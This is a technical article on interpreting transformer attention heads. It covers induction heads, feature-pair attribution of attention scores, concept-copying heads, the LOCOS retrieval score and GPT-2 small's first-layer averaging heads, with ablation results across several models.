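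According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), only prefix matching clearly distinguishes induction heads from other heads. The paper cites Bansal and colleagues (2023), who removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so induction heads differ from the others mostly in where they attend.

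Heads with high prefix-matching scores also matter for real tasks. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that ablating the top 1% or 3% of heads by this score made models much worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt, while ablating the same number of random heads did far less damage. But these ablations can't show that the heads respond only to literal repetition.

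### Changing one word and changing both

Suppose a researcher finds a head that attends strongly from the second "north" to "gate" but doesn't yet know the rule it follows. The invented weights below show how an ideal induction head would attend if the researcher replaced "north" with "west" in one or both places.

| Word before "gate" | Current word | Attention weight on "gate" |
|---|---|---|
| north | north | 0.80 |
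| north | west | 0.05 |
| west | north | 0.05 |
| west | west | 0.80 |

Changing only the current word or only the earlier one nearly stops the head's attention. Either result alone suggests that the head responds to "north". But changing both words restores the attention even though "north" no longer appears in the text, which shows that the head responds to the match between the two words. This is the relational pattern in the two-by-two table of the first section.

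The single swaps are needed alongside the joint swap because a head that attends to "gate" from everywhere would pass the joint swap, but would also keep attending to "gate" after a single swap. Testing one replacement word isn't enough either, since a head could have learned "north" and "west" as separate cases. Repeated random sequences, like those used to test head 5.1 in GPT-2 small, solve this by changing both copies together across hundreds of arbitrary tokens.

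A further swap, replacing "gate" with "door", tests the OV circuit. The head should still attend to the same position but now raise the logit of "door". A head that still raised the logit of "gate" would be completing a fixed phrase.

All of this assumes that the researcher knows which words count as a match. Exact repetition is easy to spot, but Olsson and colleagues also propose looser matches, in which A and its earlier counterpart are only similar. Replacing both words with "west" can't show which kind of similarity such a head responds to, because identical words are similar in every way. The researcher has to preserve one kind of similarity while breaking the others, which requires some idea of which kind to preserve.

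### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method that can suggest the answer. The first section gave the attention score as the dot product of a query and a key. Writing $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

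This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. So if each running vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over all pairs of parts, one from each position.

A sparse autoencoder supplies the parts. Kamath and colleagues use autoencoders trained on the residual stream, which split the vector at position $i$ into features, a constant and an error:

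$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + c + e_i .$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is how active feature $a$ is at that position, $d_a$ is its direction, $c$ is the same at every position, and $e_i$ is whatever the features fail to capture. Substituting this for both vectors gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\left[\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; R_{ij}\right],$$

where $R_{ij}$ collects every pair that involves the constant or an error. The terms add up exactly to the score. Sorting them by size gives a list of feature pairs, which is the QK attribution. (If the layer normalises its input first, the researcher freezes the scale, as with the direct logit effect.)

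Each term in the sum is a product, so it is zero if either feature is inactive. In the "north gate" example, the main pair would be "current token is north" on the query side and "previous token was north" on the key side. Suppose this pair adds 4.3 to the score for "gate". Losing it divides the exponentiated score by about 74, which lowers the attention weight from 0.80 to 0.05. Changing either "north" removes the pair, but changing both to "west" replaces it with the corresponding pair for "west" and restores the attention.

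Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Claude Haiku 3.5 with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Besides matching "Aunt" with "Aunt", the heads responsible got their scores partly from a search for any name and partly from a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the inputs to the QK circuits of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts.

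They needed to change so many heads partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't changing, fewer than half as many were enough. The experiment therefore provides evidence that the feature is a cause of the attention, but it provides little evidence about any one head.

A longer prompt shows that one head can use several matches at once. After "Aunt Mary Sue" and then a second "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". One strong pair links "Mary" with "token after Mary", and another links "name of aunt or uncle" with itself. The cross pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little.

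Because the cross pairs are weak, the head must be making at least two independent comparisons. Suppose the two strong pairs add 3 each. If the head compared the positions along only one dimension, every contribution would be a query number times a key number, $q_a k_b$. With $q_1 k_1 = 3$ and $q_2 k_2 = 3$, the two cross terms would have to multiply to 9, so they couldn't both be near zero. Kamath and colleagues call even the two-comparison account a dramatic oversimplification, since they also found a general tendency to attend to names.

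That mixture makes the joint swap harder to interpret. Replacing "Aunt" with "Captain" in both places would preserve the repetition but remove the family relation, so the attention might fall partway. A partial drop would suggest that repetition accounts for only part of the score, but it wouldn't show that the head is lexical.

QK attribution explains attention scores, not attention weights, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which affects the scores but isn't captured by features in the residual stream. Researchers usually label the features by reading strong examples, so the uncertainty about the head's name becomes uncertainty about the features' names.

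### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues used this method on another head in Claude Haiku 3.5. They had looked for induction heads with a score like prefix matching, computed on ordinary text instead of random sequences. Heads in early layers mostly copied after literal repetitions, while those in middle layers also made looser matches. The score leaves out the looser matches because it counts only repeats of the same token.

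One of the middle heads had a poem among its strongest examples. Some of its behaviour there was ordinary induction, such as attending from the "m" of "I'm" to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". But its highest attention weight in the passage was from "gleam", which hadn't occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

QK attribution explained this. The leading pair linked a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, active at "gleam", to a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. This pair has the same form as the "north" pair, but with a sound in place of a token. "Dream" and its line break correspond to A and B, and "gleam" is the new A.

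The same kind of split works for the OV circuit, pairing a feature at the attended token with a feature the head writes. The leading pair linked "current token is a line break" with "say a line break". Luger and colleagues conclude that the looseness is entirely in the QK circuit, and that once the head attends to a position, it copies like any literal induction head.

Neither of the usual kinds of evidence reveals this rule. The head's direct logit effect at "gleam" would suggest a head that predicts line breaks, and its strongest examples might suggest a poetry head. Replacing "dream" with "stone" should stop the attention, which could suggest a head for the word "dream", but the attention should remain if "dream" is replaced with "team".

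The evidence is weaker for rhyme in general than for the "ee" sound, though, because Luger and colleagues report the attribution for a single pair of positions, and both leading features concern "ee". Replacing "dream" and "gleam" with "stone" and "bone" would help distinguish the two, since a head that matches any rhyme would still attend to the line break, while a head for "ee" sounds would not. Pairs such as "dream" and "theme" would also show whether spelling plays a part.

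No single name would fit this head well, whatever that test showed. "Rhyme head" describes where it attends but wrongly suggests that it supplies rhyming words. "Line-break head" describes what it writes in this poem but would be wrong at "I'm". Naming the head's two circuits separately is more accurate. The QK circuit matches sounds at line ends, among other things, and the OV circuit copies the token it reads. The circuits of the name movers in GPT-2 small also need separate names.

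Separate names also show which experiment supports which claim. Changing the sounds tests the QK circuit, while forcing the head to attend to another token, as Elhelo and Geva did with capitals, tests the OV circuit. Luger and colleagues found other middle-layer heads that match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists, and a name based on copying alone would not distinguish them.

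### Copying a whole word

The rhyme-matching head accepts a loose match but copies the exact token. In other heads, the OV circuit copies something closer to a meaning than to a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in four open models, mainly Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with 1,024 heads.

A word such as "waxwing" might split into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A model can copy the word one token at a time or all at once. A head that copies the whole word at once should help the model predict "ax" before the model has reached "w".

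To test for this, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts with a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w". They also made a corrupted version with different tokens throughout the first half, so that there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" and patched it into the corrupted run at the same place. They then measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one position later. Averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and other phrases, this is the head's concept copying score:

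$$\text{concept copying} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\Big)$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word. For the token copying score, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the rise in probability of the next token.

A head might raise $c_2$ because it copies several tokens ahead, whatever they are. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring the same effect two tokens ahead in random sequences. In every model, the largest effect in random sequences was at most a third of the largest effect for real words and names, so the heads seem to copy meaningful units.

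In Llama-2-7b the two scores are negatively correlated, and few heads rank near the top on both. The individual effects are tiny, however. Head 14.1 has the highest concept copying score, about ten times that of the next head, but it raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average. The score is useful for ranking heads but wouldn't be enough on its own to justify naming one.

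Attention patterns give some independent support for the distinction between token heads and concept heads. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads attend to "ane". Across all heads in Llama-2-7b, token copying correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and concept copying correlated at 0.44 with attention to the end of the next word. Some heads showed both patterns. For example, head 11.2, which had the third-highest token-copying score, also attended to "ane".

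Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated the highest-ranked heads of each kind. The model read a list of ten words and had to copy the words, translate them, or give their synonyms or opposites. They used 1,024 prompts for each task and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right.

| Task in Llama-2-7b | Without the top concept heads | Without the top token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
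| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |

Ablating either set of heads impairs tasks that the model can still do without the other set. This is much stronger evidence that the two sets do different jobs than a single drop in performance would be. The model can still copy English words after losing either set because the other set can copy them. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with 80 concept heads ablated, about 8% of the model's heads.

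The intact model could repeat a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* exactly. With 32 token heads removed, it kept the meaning but changed the wording and the order of the phrases. For example, it wrote "my comments on his lines" instead of "my comments to his lines". Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The split between the two kinds of head is less clean in other cases. Ablating the concept heads damaged translation less for single-token words, so token heads may help translate those words. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they note that Pythia was trained on much less text than the other models and suggest that its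 two kinds of head may be partly fused.

### Meaning without a language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should work in another language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a prompt for translating a word, such as "child", from Spanish to Italian, and another for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They patched the concept heads' outputs from the Spanish prompt into the Japanese one. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, the same number that best separated the tasks in the ablation.

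Concept heads are contextual in what they write, by the definitions used here. A concept head that reads the token "ane" at the end of "windowpane" writes something about windows, but it would have to write something else for the same token at the end of "membrane". This is because earlier layers have gathered the whole word's meaning at that token. Replacing a Spanish noun with its French equivalent changes every token in the word but should change the head's output very little.

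Other heads, called function vector heads, supply the output language. They carry information about which task a prompt sets, such as giving opposites. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the German word into English instead of Russian. But the same kind of patch from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one failed to produce Italian.

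The two groups of heads therefore have different effects, but in both Llama models the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function vector score, by a large margin. In Llama-2-7b this is head 14.1, which could be called a concept head or a task head. The patching experiments moved whole groups of heads that included 14.1, so they can't show which name fits it, or whether both do.

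### Finding heads that write a different word

Feucht and colleagues found concept heads because they had a task in which copying a meaning had a measurable effect. Finding such heads in ordinary question answering is harder, because the word a head reads may not be the word it helps the model produce. Gema and colleagues designed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) for this case. The first section used their Eiffel Tower example to show why attention weights mislead.

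LOCOS starts from a head's direct logit effect on the correct answer, split by source position and without the final normalisation. If $y$ is the answer token, position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The score then compares the positions of the fact that answers the question, $F$, with the rest of the text:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j \in F} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|F|}{N-|F|}\sum_{j \notin F}\phi_j$$

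$N$ is the number of positions, and the fraction scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to the length of the fact. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a fact of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. The fact contributes 4.7 to the logit of the answer "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled down, 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. Without the scaling, a head that raised the logit of "Yuki" slightly from every position would look more important than one that raised it mainly from the fact. The final score is an average over every answer token in the trials that the model got right.

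Gema and colleagues show that the older method, which matches the attended token with the token the model produces, is a special case of their own score. Suppose a head copies literally, so that reading token $x_j$ writes that token's own output vector. Suppose also that the output vectors of different tokens are nearly at right angles. Then

$$\phi_j \approx A_{ij}\; u_y \cdot u_{x_j} \approx \begin{cases} A_{ij}\,\lVert u_y\rVert^2 & \text{if } x_j = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

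For a head that copies words literally, then, attention to the answer token measures nearly everything that matters. But a head may attend to "Kiasma", the name of a museum, and raise the logit of the answer, "Yuki". The older method scores none of this effect, however large, because the attended token is not the answer. With that method, the highest score of any head fell from 0.97 on texts where the answer could be copied to 0.03 on NoLiMa, where connecting the question with the fact usually takes some inference.

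Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on 800 held-out NoLiMa questions when intact, and between 0.358 and 0.402 with random heads removed.

| How Gema and colleagues chose the heads | Score without the top 5 | Score without the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching on literal texts | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing heads that matter for all output would also bring the score to zero. Gema and colleagues therefore tested the model on questions it could answer from memory, such as which country Paris is in, and on simple sums. Removing the 50 heads barely changed accuracy on these, but it lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20 on two other tests that require combining facts from a long text. So the heads seem specific to using information in the text.

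LOCOS's advantage over the older method was less consistent in other models. It found the most damaging heads in six of twelve comparisons across six models and those two further tests. On the test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, token matching found more damaging heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

The ablation method also limits what the result shows about the OV circuit. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with an average one, which spread its attention almost evenly over the text, but left its value and output matrices unchanged. The collapse shows that the model needs these heads to attend selectively. Gema and colleagues used what the heads write only to choose which heads to ablate.

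LOCOS is more useful for finding heads than for naming them. A high score means that a head raises the right answer when it reads the relevant fact. The head could be copying a name, linking a museum to its city, or carrying a meaning from one word to another. Swapping the museum for one in another city and checking whether the head still raises "Yuki" would help distinguish these possibilities.

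Even the label "non-literal retrieval heads", from the paper's title, is too narrow. In five of the six models, removing these heads also damaged retrieval when the answer could be copied word for word, though less severely. Gema and colleagues conclude that some of the heads serve both kinds of retrieval.

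## First-layer heads that average over the surrounding text

Induction heads and name movers put much of their attention on one or two tokens, so a researcher can ask what those tokens have in common. Some heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small spread their attention thinly over a long stretch of text, and their attention weights depend only weakly on the words there. A researcher learns little about such a head from the passages with the highest attention weights, because no weight is very high. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out what six of these heads do together.

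### Splitting attention into position and content

In the first layer, the running vector at position $j$ is the embedding of token $t_j$ plus a learned vector for the position. For a fixed query, the attention score is linear in the vector the head reads, so without layer normalisation it would split into a part for the token and a part for the position. Layer normalisation prevents an exact split because it divides each vector by a scale that depends on both the token and the position.

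Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, kept the scale exact and split the attention score into six terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares the two positions, and two compare a token with a position. The remaining two come from the query's bias, and one depends only on the attended token while the other depends only on its position. In the two heads they examined most closely, the terms comparing a token with a position had little effect on the attention weights.

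Gibson approximated the scale instead, so that token and position separate completely. This works fairly well because the token and position vectors are nearly at right angles and the length of the position vectors changes slowly along the text. The approximate pattern typically distributes about 5% of the attention differently from the true one.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum of the two parts into a product. For a fixed current token at position $n$, the attention weight on position $j$ is

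$$A_{nj} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_j \cdot \text{con}(t_j)}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_{k \le n} \text{pos}_k \cdot \text{con}(t_k) .$$

The numbers $\text{pos}_j$, which Gibson calls the positional kernel, sum to 1 and are the attention weights the head would have if all the tokens were identical. The factor $\text{con}(t)$ depends on the token. When two tokens have equal $\text{pos}_j$, one with a factor of 2 gets twice the weight of one with a factor of 1.

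Gibson found three shapes of kernel in this layer. Some heads concentrate on the nearest tokens, some attend almost evenly to the whole text, and some have kernels that decay slowly with distance. The six heads that Gibson combined (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have slowly decaying kernels that look much alike.

### Why the denominator stays stable

The denominator $D$ depends on every token in the text, which makes the head hard to describe one token at a time. But $D$ is also a weighted average of the content factors, and an average over many tokens doesn't vary much. If the earlier tokens are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then

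$$\text{Var}(D) = \text{Var}(\text{con}) \sum_{j<n} \text{pos}_j^2 .$$

When a head gives equal weight to $m$ tokens, the sum of the squared weights is $1/m$. Suppose 40% of the tokens are stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") with a factor of 2, and the rest have a factor of 1. The average factor is 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation of $D$ is 0.049, or 3.5% of its average. Over four tokens, it is 0.245, or 17.5%. The argument therefore holds only if the kernel is broad and the content factors don't differ too much.

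Words in real text are not drawn independently, so Gibson checked the result on 1,000 passages from OpenWebText, with "the" as the current token halfway through the context window. For each head, $D$ clustered around a central value. It varied most in heads 0, 6 and 8, which emphasise stop words to different degrees.

Computer code, which has an unusual share of stop words, produced outliers for heads 6 and 8. In the invented example, a text with only 10% stop words has a $D$ of about 1.1 instead of 1.4, so the weight on each word that isn't a stop word rises by about 27%. The mathematics implies a stable denominator only while the mix of tokens stays the same. The denominator is also similar across most web text, but this is an observation about these particular heads.

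### From one calibration text to a hundred neurons

Once $D$ is treated as a constant, each token adds a fixed vector to the head's output, scaled only by its position. Gibson gave all six heads the same kernel, the median of their own, and added up their vectors for each token. The dot product of that total with the input weights of an MLP neuron in the same layer gives one number per token, $c(t)$, after allowing for layer normalisation. The six heads' contribution to the neuron's input is then approximately

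$$\sum_{j \le n} \text{pos}_j \, c(t_j) .$$

Everything here except the six denominators comes from the weights. Gibson's forum post *positional kernels of attention heads* explains that the denominators depend on the text, so a method based only on weights can't find them. Gibson took them from a single calibration text with an average share of stop words, again with "the" as the current token. With these values, $c(t)$ can be computed for the whole vocabulary and all 3,072 neurons in the layer without running the model again.

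Gibson kept the neurons whose twentieth-largest token contribution was above 5.0. The paper's abstract mentions hundreds of neurons, but according to the post, this threshold leaves about 100.

One of them, neuron 704, gets its largest positive contributions from tokens such as "favour", "centre", "whilst", "London" and "BBC", and its largest negative ones from "color", "center", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson describes it as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. The neuron wasn't active on the calibration text, so its strongest examples from that text wouldn't have shown this distinction. Gibson compares the sum of these contributions to naive Bayes classification, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent.

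The three highest tokens on the positive list are the fragments "pract", "foc" and "recogn". This is probably because GPT-2 has a single token for "recognize", which is on the negative list, but splits "recognise" into pieces. A researcher looking only for whole words would miss some of the strongest evidence the neuron receives.

Gibson also had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, label the neurons from their top 50 tokens, and it labelled the same list "UK Culture and Governance". Both labels fit, because the contributions of "favour" and "London" add up. An American newspaper's report from London and a British writer's account of Texas would each contain both British and American tokens, and neither label predicts which would outweigh the other.

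Neuron 508 is a clearer case, with "Jupiter", "telescope", "galaxies" and "wavelength" among its top tokens. Others are more doubtful, such as neuron 1292, which DeepSeek-R1 labelled "Health and Nutrition" and called coherent, although its top tokens include "income", "apartments", "coins" and "Mountains" alongside "protein" and "cholesterol".

### How well the approximation predicts the real contribution

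To test the approximation, Gibson put "the" at each position in turn, ran the model on the altered text, and multiplied the six heads' actual output by the neuron's input weights. Across 1,000 random texts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual contributions was 0.9485 for the selected neurons, and the median fraction of variance left unexplained was 0.1426. If the predictions had no consistent error in level or scale, that correlation would leave only about 10% of the variance unexplained, so such errors probably account for much of the remaining 4 percentage points.

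Gibson reports a small systematic bias in some neurons and has no explanation for it. The cause is clearer for neuron 1710, which responds to religious text. The approximation consistently underestimates the heads' contribution on the Bible, which has an abnormal share of stop words. Gibson suggests using a calibration text from the same domain, such as a program when studying code.

These are good results for an approximation that needs so little data, but they describe only what the six heads add to a neuron's input. The neuron's activation also depends on the current token, the other six heads and the MLP's non-linear function. Both the calibration and the test used "the" as the current token throughout, so the test gives little evidence about how well the approximation works for other current tokens.

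### What one swap can change

The token swap test works poorly on an averaging head. If the head gives equal weight to 100 tokens, replacing one changes only 1% of what goes into the average. Translating the passage changes nearly everything except names, numbers and punctuation. Changing its subject leaves most of the stop words in place, but if those make up 40% of the text, up to 60% of what goes into the average still changes.

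This invented example uses a neuron like 704. The passage has 100 equally weighted tokens. Twenty are British words that contribute +6 each, and the other 80 contribute nothing. The American counterpart of each British word would contribute −6.

| Change to the passage | Tokens replaced | Heads' contribution to the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.20 |
| One British word becomes American | 1 | 1.08 |
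| All the British words become American | 20 | −1.20 |
| New subject, with no British or American words | 60 | 0.00 |

Replacing "colour" with "color" changes that token's contribution by 12, the largest possible difference in this example, but lowers the total only from 1.20 to 1.08. Most swaps would change the total less, because the new word would contribute about as much as the old one. A researcher who saw such a small change could easily conclude that the word doesn't matter, especially after seeing attention in an induction head drop almost to zero when one token changes.

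A null result from one swap therefore doesn't show that a head ignores words. The effect is small compared with the differences between passages, but it isn't lost in noise, because the rest of the text stays the same and the model's computation is repeatable. Dividing the change by the attention weight on the swapped token corrects for the small size. Here, 0.12 divided by 0.01 recovers the difference of 12 between the two words. One can also replace more and more words and check whether the effect grows in proportion, as it should if the head is averaging.

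The position of the swap matters too, because the real kernels decay with distance. If the weight fell by 2% with each step back, the nearest token would get a weight of about 0.02 and a token 80 places further back about 0.004, so the same swap would have about five times the effect at the nearer position.

For these heads, a swap test should measure the output. If "colour" and "color" have the same content factor, swapping them changes what the head writes but doesn't change the attention pattern.

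### Lexical in what it reads, contextual in what it writes

The input to a first-layer head is token embeddings that contain no information from the surrounding text. As long as the softmax denominator is stable, "colour" therefore makes the same contribution in a cricket report as in a paint catalogue, apart from the effect of its position. Replacing "colour" with "color" lowers the total by 0.12 in both texts, so the interaction term from the two-by-two swap table is zero and the head is lexical by the working definition used here.

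But at the word "the", the same head writes one vector in an article about astronomy and a very different one in an article about British politics. Someone who looked only at this output would call the head contextual, and Gibson calls the neurons that read the output context-sensitive. "Lexical" and "contextual" are both correct, because the first describes what the head takes from each token and the second describes what it adds at the current position.

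An averaging head's output reflects little more than which words are nearby. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give almost the same average, and "bank" contributes the same amount in a passage about a river as in a financial report. Shuffling the words of a passage would test this. The output of an averaging head should change slightly, since the kernel gives nearby words somewhat more weight, but the output of a head that depends on phrases should change much more.

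A more formal way of sorting heads has trouble with even attention too. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, say that a head acts positionally on a text if each earlier position keeps its attention score whichever token vector is placed there. It acts symbolically if each token vector keeps its score wherever it is placed. They prove that

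$$\text{Var}(s) \le \overline{\delta_{\text{pos}}^2} + \overline{\delta_{\text{sym}}^2} ,$$

where $s$ stands for the scores on the earlier positions. The two terms on the right are the mean squared changes in score in the positional and symbolic tests, over all rearrangements of the earlier tokens. If both are zero, all the scores must be equal. A head can therefore pass both tests only by attending evenly, and a perfectly even averaging head passes both. The classification then says nothing about what the head is for.

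Urrutia and colleagues tested real models by swapping two blocks of text and checking whether a head's attention stayed in the same place (positional) or moved with the text (symbolic). In Google's Gemma-2-2b, heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic, on prompts that paired 256 names with colours. Swapping whole blocks avoids some of the dilution that affects single words, but the test measures only attention weights, not the head's output.

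It isn't clear how far Gibson's account applies to models like Gemma, which encode position by rotating queries and keys. Gibson left them out because position and content are harder to separate in them. For example, a head could attend more to one token than to another at even positions and less at odd ones.

Even in GPT-2 small, head 6, one of Gibson's six averaging heads, could instead be named for joining the pieces of a split word. Kamoda and colleagues looked for heads that do this, for instance by attending from "iens" to "sap" in "sapiens". For each current token, they ranked the whole vocabulary by the term that compares each candidate with the current token, then checked whether the tokens that often come just before it in real text ranked high. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored highest, at 0.88. Head 6 came third at 0.79, ahead of head 4 at 0.69, although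 head 4 ranks "sap" first for "iens".

The two findings are compatible. The score of 0.79 depends only on the tokens' ranking, so head 6 could rank "sap" very high for "iens" and still spread its attention widely if the attention scores differ only slightly. Gibson also kept "the" as the current token, where there is no split word to join. Head 6 might average over the passage at "the" and attend more narrowly at "iens". Measuring its attention at the ends of split words in running text would test this.

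## Two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that the attended words do not explain

The averaging heads in GPT-2 small's first layer read only words, though they read many at once. A head in a middle layer can put nearly all its attention on one word mostly because of other information that earlier layers have added to the vector at that word's position. Luger and colleagues describe two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 whose functions are hard to see from the words they attend to.

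They examined both with HeadVis, the tool from the first section, which Anthropic released in May 2026. A user typically starts from a scatter plot of a model's heads, picks one that is extreme on some measure, and reads passages with the head's attention marked on them. In the code that Luger and colleagues released, these passages come from every tenth of the head's range of activity, so a user can check a label against weak examples as well as strong ones. Other views plot the head's queries, keys and outputs, or show the QK attribution for one pair of positions. To test a guess, the researchers could type in a new passage, or pick two positions and rank all the model's heads by how strongly they attend between those positions. The public code doesn't include the ranking, and users have to write their own code to accept new passages. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions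 and more SAEs*, announced ready-made pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which make the basic views easy to try.

### A head first found in multiple-choice questions

One of the two heads belongs to a type that Kamath and colleagues found by asking Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A fairly small group of heads attended from the end of the prompt to the option "1945". QK attribution linked a "correct answer" feature on that option to a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query side also had a constant term that favoured correct answers regardless of the prompt. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and strengthened it on A or C, the model's answer shifted as this account predicts.

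In November 2025, Anthropic defined an "answer selection head" as one for which selecting an answer is at least one of its mechanisms, so the head may also do other things. Kamath and colleagues had similarly warned that the labels in their diagrams describe a head's role on the prompt they studied, and that they didn't expect the head to have only that role in other text.

When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads in HeadVis, none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. This didn't surprise them, because such questions are a small part of the data and a model is unlikely to use a whole head for them. But the attention patterns in the examples gave only a vague idea of what the head did instead, which they say is typical of heads in the middle layers.

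They next tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If a head has several unrelated jobs, its queries, keys or outputs may form separate clusters when plotted along these directions. The line-width head, covered in the next section, did form separate clusters, but the answer-selection head produced one continuous cloud.

A single cloud in the PCA plot is weak evidence that the head has a single job, because the jobs might separate only along directions that the plot leaves out. Clusters can also mislead if they differ in ways that don't affect the attention scores. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

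Feature attributions were more informative. In every example Luger and colleagues examined, the head's OV circuit copied the content stored at the attended token, much as an induction head does. The QK circuit varied more. In a multiple-choice question it used the features that Kamath and colleagues had found, but it used different ones in a text about classifying sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues saw a common pattern, in which the key feature marks some content as relevant and the query feature is active when the model is about to produce content that fits the mark.

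The examples follow this same pattern with different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore be making one general comparison or storing a collection of separate rules that happen to look alike.

### Different features with similar keys

To decide between these, Luger and colleagues compared features after the head's own weights had transformed them. Let $d_a$ and $d_b$ be the directions of two features in the residual stream. The head turns them into the keys $W_K d_a$ and $W_K d_b$, and the similarity of the keys is

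$$\cos(W_K d_a,\, W_K d_b) = \frac{(W_K d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)}{\lVert W_K d_a\rVert\,\lVert W_K d_b\rVert}.$$

This cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. An attention score depends on the attended position only through its key, so if two features have the same key, every query gives them the same score.

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, with "correct answer" along (1, 0, 0) and "the sentiment that applies here" along (0, 1, 0). These directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If the head maps them to the keys (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the cosine rises to 0.92. A query of (3, 0) then gives both keys a score of 3, before the usual scaling.

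Luger and colleagues found this kind of convergence in the real head. Most of the features whose keys were closest to that of "correct answer" were not about multiple-choice questions, but they marked content as relevant in other ways. These features were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream. The same happened on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, they made a similar comparison for a feature about years, and the features most strongly connected to it were all about years.

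This supports a single function because the head's weights discard the differences between kinds of relevant content and keep what they have in common, which a set of unrelated rules wouldn't need to do. But unrelated rules could still produce the same result. If a quiz query never appears alongside a sentiment key, a match between them would do no harm, so training puts little pressure on the weights to keep them apart.

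Some overlap is also unavoidable, because the dictionary has ten million features and a head's keys often have only 64 or 128 dimensions. Among ten million random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest to any given one would have a cosine of a little over 0.4. Chance can't easily explain why the closest features all concern relevant content, though this is less surprising if "relevant" is read loosely. Anthropic's November update compared the interaction between the two multiple-choice features with that of 1,000 random pairs, and a similar baseline would help here.

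Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give another reason for caution in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and computed its virtual weights, which measure how strongly one component acts on another regardless of the text. The largest such weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight affects the predictions about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from the same token, and its small effect makes them worse. They attribute weights like this to interference, which arises because the model must pass many connections through a narrow channel.

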